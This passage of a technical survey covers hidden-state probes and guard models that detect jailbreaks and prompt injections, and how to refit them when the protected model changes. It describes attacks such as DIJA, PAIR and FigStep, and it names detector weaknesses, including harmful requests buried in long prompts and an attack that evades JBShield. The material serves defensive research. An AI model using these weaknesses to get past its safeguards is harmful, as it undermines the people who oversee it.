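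The study also doesn't cover hybrid models, which combine attention and state-space layers. A detector could read the hidden state that passes between the two kinds of layer. But the depth at which the signal becomes readable may depend on where the attention layers are, so a team would have to test each position instead of reusing one from a transformer.

### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far write an answer one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by mask tokens, which are placeholders for the answer. It replaces the masks with tokens over several steps and can fill in many positions at once. Each token can use information from the tokens after it as well as those before it.

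The model therefore has hidden states for the whole answer before it generates a word. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector could use these states. They trained one linear probe on the average last-layer hidden state over the prompt's tokens and another on the last-layer average over the masked answer positions. The training data was 1,024 plain harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones.

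Their defence, ReFuse, combines the two probabilities:

score = λ · p(prompt) + (1 − λ) · p(answer)

It refuses the request if the score reaches a threshold. Hazimeh and colleagues chose the weight λ and the threshold separately for each model. This table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, and in the last row the percentage of harmless prompts it refused:

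| Test | No defence | Prompt probe | Answer probe | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests from HarmBench | 13.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request automatically | 100 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| ReNeLLM, which nests the request in another task | 100 | 23.3 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
| DIJA, which puts mask tokens inside the prompt | 97.1 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Average of all nine tests | 63.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 3.3 |
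| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 12.2 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 15.6 |

The two probes were almost equally good on average but missed different attacks. The difference is clearest on DIJA, an attack that writes only part of the harmful text and leaves masks for the model to fill in. The visible fragments may give the prompt probe little to detect. The hidden states at the answer positions depend on the whole prompt and may already reflect the answer taking shape. Hazimeh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that diffusion models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing it.

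Another possibility is that masks inside a prompt raise the answer probe's score whatever the request. These results don't rule that out, because the harmless test prompts were science, maths and coding questions and XSTest. Testing harmless prompts in DIJA's format would help check this.

In a diffusion model, adding the answer masks changes the prompt's hidden states, because the prompt's tokens can attend to the masks. Hazimeh and colleagues therefore run the prompt alone for the prompt probe, then run it again with the masks.

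Skipping the separate run saves computation but makes the prompt probe worse. A prompt probe trained and tested with the masks present let through 85.7% of DIJA attacks, up from 63.4%. Using this probe in ReFuse raised the average attack success rate only from 3.3% to 4.2%, but it raised refusals of ordinary harmless questions from 0.7% to 4.6%.

A ReFuse detector built for one model also worked on a closely related one. LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA-8B after a short round of preference training. The detector built for LLaDA-8B cut average attack success on LLaDA 1.5 to 2.6%, compared with 4.0% for LLaDA 1.5's own detector. When both detectors were used on LLaDA-8B, the one built for LLaDA 1.5 did slightly worse, with average attack success of 4.3% compared with 3.3% for LLaDA-8B's own.

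ReFuse was much less effective on Dream-7B, a different diffusion model. It reduced the average attack success rate from 44.3% to 13.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% from adding a safety reminder to the prompt, and still let through 87.2% of ReNeLLM attacks. The answer probe alone caught none of those attacks, so access to the answer positions doesn't guarantee a useful signal.

An attacker who could see ReFuse's score did better against LLaDA-8B. PAIR used the score to rewrite each request repeatedly and had succeeded on 11% of requests after nine rounds. Hazimeh and colleagues didn't test attackers who can compute how each change to a prompt would affect the probes.

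### Vision-language models

A vision-language model uses an image encoder to turn a picture into a series of vectors. It converts these to the width of the language model's hidden states and places them alongside the text tokens. The language model then processes both in the same layers. A detector can still read the last token's hidden state, which can contain information from the image as well as the text. This matters because an attacker can write a harmful request inside an image, which a text-only filter would miss.

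*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of refusal using a list of words common in refusals or warnings, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At each layer, it applies the logit lens to the last token and computes the cosine similarity between the resulting word scores and a vector that has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other word.

They chose the detector's layers using a few safe and unsafe examples, some with images. For each layer, they subtracted the average similarity for the safe examples from the average for the unsafe ones. The detector uses the range from the first to the last layer where this gap is larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers, the range was layers 16 to 29, counting from 0.

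The refusal signal was weaker and peaked later for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and it peaked later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model first has to combine the image with the text, which delays its response to the harmful content. They also report that attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

Choosing the right layers made a large difference for images. On FigImg, a set of harmful requests written inside images, the AUROC was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 without the selected ones. On the text version, it was 0.925, 0.861 and 0.630. However, the harmless examples came from MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, so they had little in common with the attacks. Some of the examples used to choose layers also had the same format as the test attacks.

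Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, tested both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. At each layer, their detector compares the last token's hidden state with those of about 65,000 labelled examples. It finds the k most similar examples and calculates the share that are malicious. The final score is the average of these shares over a range of layers:

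score = average over chosen layers of (malicious neighbours / k)

The labelled examples include both text and images. Azov and colleagues chose the layer range, k and threshold separately for each kind of input. These were the best layers and thresholds in three small models, counting layers from 0:

| Model | Number of layers | Layers for text | Layers for images | Threshold for text | Threshold for images |
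|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 0–16 | 17–33 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32 | 0–15 | 8–15 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 24 | 12–23 | 18–23 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

In all three models, the useful layers for images start later than those for text, which fits the delay in HiddenDetect. The size of the difference varies greatly. Gemma's two ranges don't overlap, while all of Phi's image layers lie within its text range. The text and image tests also used different attacks, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. Showing the same requests as text and as images would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the input format.

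The thresholds vary even more. A score of 0.5 on an image would be well above the threshold in Phi but well below it in the other two models. Azov and colleagues tested how much this matters by choosing one set of layers and other settings for Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, then applying them to Gemma-4-E2B. They kept the relative depth of the layers but stored new examples from Gemma-4.

With the old threshold, the F1 score on Gemma-4 was 0.62 for text and 0.68 for images. A new threshold alone raised these to 0.79 and 0.98. On Phi-3.5, a new threshold raised the image score from 0.50 to 0.99, slightly more than refitting every setting did. But a new threshold didn't improve the image score on Gemma-3. That score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 only after the researchers also chose new layers and settings. SmolVLM2 scored at most 0.44 on images with every method they tried.

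New thresholds didn't always keep false positives low. Azov and colleagues set them to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation examples, but on the test data the fully refitted detector flagged 6% of harmless texts on Gemma-3 and 11% of harmless images on Phi-3.5.

They also tested HiddenDetect, with thresholds chosen under the same limit. It flagged no harmless images, but it missed every image jailbreak and 91% of injections in images, for an F1 score of 0.11. The jailbreaks came from FigStep, the attack behind the FigImg test, on which HiddenDetect had reported a respectable AUROC. As with ShieldGemma, a good AUROC is compatible with a low detection rate at the chosen threshold.

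An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one kind of attack. On Gemma-3, the fully refitted SALLIE caught 99% of the attacks in VPI-Bench, a set of injections aimed at models that operate computers. It missed all 140 injections from another benchmark, Astra, which the researchers had turned into images of text. On Phi-3.5, the same method caught every attack in both sets.

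## How should a defence be fitted to a particular model?

When a team replaces the model it protects, it can usually keep its labelled prompts, its tests and its method for training a probe. It should expect to choose the layer again, fit new probe weights and set a new threshold. The old probe weights have a good chance of working only if the new model comes from the same base model, and even then the old threshold may fail.

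| Part of the defence | Successor of the same base model | Larger model in the family | Another family | Another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled prompts | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep, and add new kinds of input, such as images |
| Layer | Keep, then test the layers around it | Start at the same relative depth, then search | Search all layers | Search all layers |
| Token position | Recheck if the chat template has changed | Recheck if the chat template has changed | Find again | Find again |
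| Probe weights | Compare the old ones with new ones | Refit | Refit, or translate with a fitted map | Refit |
| Threshold | Reset | Reset | Reset | Reset |
| Refusal direction and strength, if the defence intervenes | Recompute | Recompute | Recompute | Recompute, and check for side effects such as changed expert routing |
| Separate guard model | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep if it accepts the same inputs |

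A team can reuse labelled prompts with a new model if the labels describe the text. The team has to collect new labels if they describe the model's behaviour, such as whether it refused a request or whether a jailbreak succeeded.

The evidence conflicts on whether a probe trained on one model will still work on its successor. Tsatsos's probes worked almost as well after distillation, but many of Duan's got much worse after fine-tuning. Testing the probe on labelled prompts takes little effort and shows whether it works on the new model.

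Resetting the threshold has the most consistent support. Old thresholds worked badly after distillation and on Gemma-4, even where the signal itself had survived.

The best type of probe may also vary between models. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe on the prompt's average hidden state, z, and add terms that respond to combinations of its numbers:

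score = b + w·z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + Σ μᵣ(vᵣ·z)³ + …

A team can extend a linear probe into a polynomial one by training one power at a time and freezing the earlier terms, so the linear probe still works by itself. The detector computes the higher terms only when the lower ones give an uncertain result. In tests on four models with up to 30 billion parameters, the extra terms raised accuracy on some models by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompt. A team can therefore fit a linear probe to the new model first and add terms only if they help.

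### Anthropic's probe

Two large developers have described the probes they use in production. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe scores every token of a conversation, including the model's answer. For token t, it joins the hidden states from all L layers into one long vector and computes a linear score:

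z(t) = w · [h(t, 1), h(t, 2), …, h(t, L)] + b

A single odd token could cause a false alarm, so in training the probe's scores are averages over 16 tokens. In deployment, the probe uses a running average, which needs only one stored number:

new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average

The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may have a harmless opening, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight each position's training error by e^(average score), divided by the sum of these values over all positions. If the average is −4 at the opening and 3 at the harmful part, the two positions get 0.1% and 99.9% of the weight. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on any confident false alarm, so training penalises it heavily.

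Attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe about 1.4% of the time on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to break earlier defences. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Reading every layer also removes the need to choose a layer when the model changes.

The probe takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

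### Combining the probe with a classifier

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system doesn't refuse. It sends the conversation to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, a false-positive rate that would be unacceptable if each flag meant a refusal. The combination also catches more attacks than either detector alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

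Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. They paid people to look for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Protected model | Computing cost, relative to the oldest system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
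| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

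Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the version Anthropic published in 2025.

The gain in security is less certain. About 1,700 hours of attacks turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. But a rate based on one event is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.028 per 1,000, above the oldest system's rate. The systems also protected different models.

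The size of the drop in refusal rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 version's 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when measured against the reimplementation in the table. Two of the intermediate systems refused less often.

### What Anthropic reports about refitting

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives no procedure for moving its probe to a new model and doesn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The probes in its experiments read activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the deployed probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects.

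Several details suggest that refitting is manageable. The training labels describe the conversations, so they can be used with any model. Using more than about a quarter of the training data didn't improve the probe. Cunningham and colleagues also found that recomputing activations during training was faster than storing and reloading them, and let them train several versions of the probe at once.

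The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 should be checked again after refitting, because they multiply raw scores. If a new probe's scores are typically twice as large, the same weight gives it twice the influence. The thresholds for sending a conversation to the classifier and for refusing it would also need resetting.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic post, compares ways of reusing a model's computation to detect harmful requests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% as much compute as the protected model. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer did slightly better than a classifier that needs 25% as much.

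The post's detectors all used the Claude 3 Sonnet family, so the post doesn't test refitting either. It does show that test prompts can be reused across models, because some of its attacks came from people who had been attacking Claude 3.5 models. Those people weren't trying to evade the probes, though, so the results don't show how well the probes would work against someone who was.

### Google's probes for Gemini

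Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash that used activations from the layer halfway through the model.

Long prompts caused the worst failures. A probe that averages over all tokens misses a short harmful request in a long document. If 50 harmful tokens each score 5 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, and all the others score −1, the average is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

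The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the highest score over short stretches of text instead. It passes each token's hidden state through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This table compares it with two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier:

| Error | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
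|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

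If tested only on short prompts, the attention probe would have looked almost as good as the selected probe. Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixed most of the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, and every refit would incur that cost again.

Kramár and colleagues set each threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions. These weights reflect how much each kind of error matters to the team using the model, so the team can keep them when the model changes and use them to find the new threshold. They also chose thresholds using different kinds of prompts from those in the final test, which gives a more realistic estimate of how well a threshold will work in practice.

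By this weighted measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.6% and Flash had 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing only the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

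The paper's main text doesn't describe refitting the probe for a new Gemini model, but an additional experiment on Gemma-2-9B shows one way a refit could go wrong. A linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814 over a set of tasks such as ethics and news classification, while a linear classifier from earlier work had reached 0.944 on the same model. The researchers blame their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with many more weights. A poor score after a refit may therefore reflect the training settings rather than the new model's signal.

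A probe's design mattered more than the random starting point of its training. Picking the best of 100 training runs on validation data typically cut the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas the best design had an error 3.9 points lower than the averaged linear probe.

### Automatic calibration in JBShield

Some defences come with a procedure for choosing their settings, which makes them easy to apply to a new model. JBShield needs only a small set of harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts. At each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the model's representations of every harmful prompt and every harmless one, then picks the layer with the lowest average similarity.

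To find the direction at that layer, JBShield pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones and uses the difference between each pair's hidden states as a row of a matrix D. The direction in which the pairs differ most is D's top singular vector, the vector v of length 1 that makes D·v as long as possible. It repeats both steps with jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts to get its jailbreak layer and direction.

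A team could quickly run this procedure on a new model, but the resulting defence would have the same design weakness. JBShield flags a prompt only if both its harmfulness score and its jailbreak score are high enough, so an attacker has to lower only one of them. Derya and Sunar used this to build an attack on Llama-3-8B. It succeeded 46% of the time on average against the detector, in a setting where JBShield had reported no successes. Against the full defence, which also changes the model's activations, it succeeded up to 31% of the time. Recalibrating with 10 to 50 examples didn't fix the problem.

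JBShield also chooses its jailbreak layer separately for each type of attack, which assumes that the defender knows what type to expect.

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, compares a prompt with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. This gives 15 cosine similarities. The defence then measures how unusual the combination is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

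distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (x − μ))

Here x contains the prompt's 15 numbers, μ contains their averages over ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. If two layers' similarities normally rise and fall together, a prompt with a high similarity at one layer and a low similarity at the other gets a large distance, even if neither number is unusual alone.

The new defence had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that broke JBShield. An attacker who knew how the new defence worked succeeded at most 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The defence needs no jailbreak examples for calibration, so a team could refit it with ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. However, the study covers only attacks that add an optimised string of characters. A persuasive request in normal prose might not produce an unusual pattern.

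### TERM: intervening without a stored direction

TERM, the defence for which Dang and colleagues compared layers, uses attention entropy instead of stored directions. It measures this entropy near the end of the prompt and again as the model writes its answer. If attention becomes more spread out than it was in the prompt and stays that way, a control signal C rises towards 1.

TERM uses C to weaken what one layer adds to the hidden states of the most recent tokens:

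new output = input + ω × (old output − input)

ω = 1 − βC, but never below −1

When C is close to 0, ω is close to 1 and the layer works almost normally. With β = 2, a C of 0.5 removes the layer's contribution, and a higher C reverses it.

Dang and colleagues tested TERM against seven kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. It stopped an average of 97.0% of attacks on one model and 98.4% on another. On all three, it stopped more attacks and caused fewer unnecessary refusals than the seven other defences they compared it with. They also tested it on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

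TERM measures each prompt against its own baseline, so it has no direction to recompute for a new model. It also rescales changes in attention by their recent size, which should reduce differences between models. But the layer it uses is still specific to each model, and it has about ten other settings, including the lengths of its measurement windows, the margin it allows for harmless prompts, the point at which the signal starts to rise and the strength β. A team would need to test these on harmless as well as harmful requests, because Dang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless answers can also produce a lasting change in attention.

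### Using a separate guard model

A guard model reads only text, so it doesn't need refitting when the protected model's hidden states change. Alotaibi and Ahmed's prompt-only safeguards, for instance, blocked the same share of prompts on both models. A guard is also the only one of these options that a team can use without access to the protected model's activations.

The main disadvantage of guards is cost. Cunningham and colleagues estimate in the 2025 post that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Guards can also add a delay. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guards, while their own probe on Llama-3.1-8B took less than one millisecond.

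That probe, a small neural network on the last layer, was about as accurate as some guards with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset, its F1 score was 0.835, compared with 0.819 for WildGuard and 0.773 for Llama Guard 3. On another dataset, BeaverTails, it scored 0.827 and the best guard scored 0.899. The comparison is loose because Khatri and colleagues trained the probe on each dataset's own examples and took the guards' scores from other papers. The probe scored 0.991 on WildJailbreak, but they left jailbreaks out of that test.

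Guards and probes miss different attacks. In the Gemini tests, Flash missed more known jailbreaks than the selected probe did, but half as many of the attacks rewritten as stories. Guards that read only the answer can miss disguised harmful content, such as an answer that uses innocent-sounding code names defined in the prompt. Anthropic's classifier reads both sides of the conversation for this reason.

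A team can get much of the benefit of a guard at lower cost by running it only on requests that a probe has flagged. The 2025 post gives this formula:

total cost = probe cost + share of harmless requests passed on × guard cost

Together, the probe and guard add about 1.5% to the cost of running the model. This uses the post's illustrative costs of 0.1% for the probe and 25% for the guard, and assumes the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the guard, as Anthropic's does. However, the guard never checks a request that the probe doesn't flag, so the probe's threshold matters after a change of model even if the guard stays the same.

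### Moving a probe from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-14B

Suppose a team has a linear probe on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The team wants to switch to the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers and a width of 5,120. Because the widths differ, the team can't use the probe's weights directly on the new model.

The team starts with the labelled prompts it used for Llama. It sets aside matched pairs and at least one unfamiliar source of prompts for testing, and checks that clues such as final punctuation don't reveal the labels. It then runs the prompts through Qwen with Qwen's own chat template. If the Llama probe read the last token of the request, the team has to find that token again, because counting back the same number of tokens from the end of the prompt could land on a template token.

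The next step is to choose which layer to probe. In Qwen2.5-14B, every layer Tsatsos chose was deeper than layer 27, which is at the same relative depth as his median choice for Llama-3.1-8B. The team should therefore fit a probe to each of Qwen's 48 layers and compare them on validation prompts. It could also fit a single probe that reads all the layers together, as Anthropic does, which would take 245,760 weights.

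A probe on one layer has 5,120 weights and a constant to fit. As a rough guide to how many labels this takes, Wu and Wei's all-layer probe on the base version of this model needed 5,500 to reach an error of 0.05 on plain requests, and far more for jailbreaks.

If the team has too few labels, it can translate the old probe with a map fitted on unlabelled text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. Here the map would be a 4,096 by 5,120 matrix, with about 21 million entries. Sadeghi and Becker's translated probes lost some accuracy, and they didn't test probes for harm, so a translated probe is better used as a stopgap or as a baseline for the refitted probe.

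The team then tests the new probe on the prompts it set aside. It compares the probe's AUROC on matched pairs with that of a text-only classifier trained on the same examples, and measures how many jailbreaks the probe catches at the false-positive rate the team plans to use. The team should also have someone who knows about the probe attack the complete system. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, which a test of the probe alone would miss.

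The last step is to set the threshold on the team's own traffic. Suppose the team wants to flag 0.1% of harmless requests. It scores 100,000 recent requests without blocking any, and sets the threshold to flag the 100 highest scores. Reviewers read those 100 and remove any that are harmful, and the team then adjusts the threshold so that it flags 0.1% of the harmless requests.

It then checks the threshold on 50,000 new requests from different days. A threshold that meets the target would flag about 50 of them, and usually between 36 and 64 given random variation. If the threshold flags 120, and reviewers find that nearly all are harmless, it is too low.

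The team should also break the flags down by subject. If 2,000 of the 50,000 requests are about computer security and 40 of the 50 flags are on those requests, people asking about security face a false-positive rate of up to 2%, which is 20 times the target. The team could add harmless security requests to the harmless training examples and refit the probe, or pass flagged requests to a guard model instead of refusing them.
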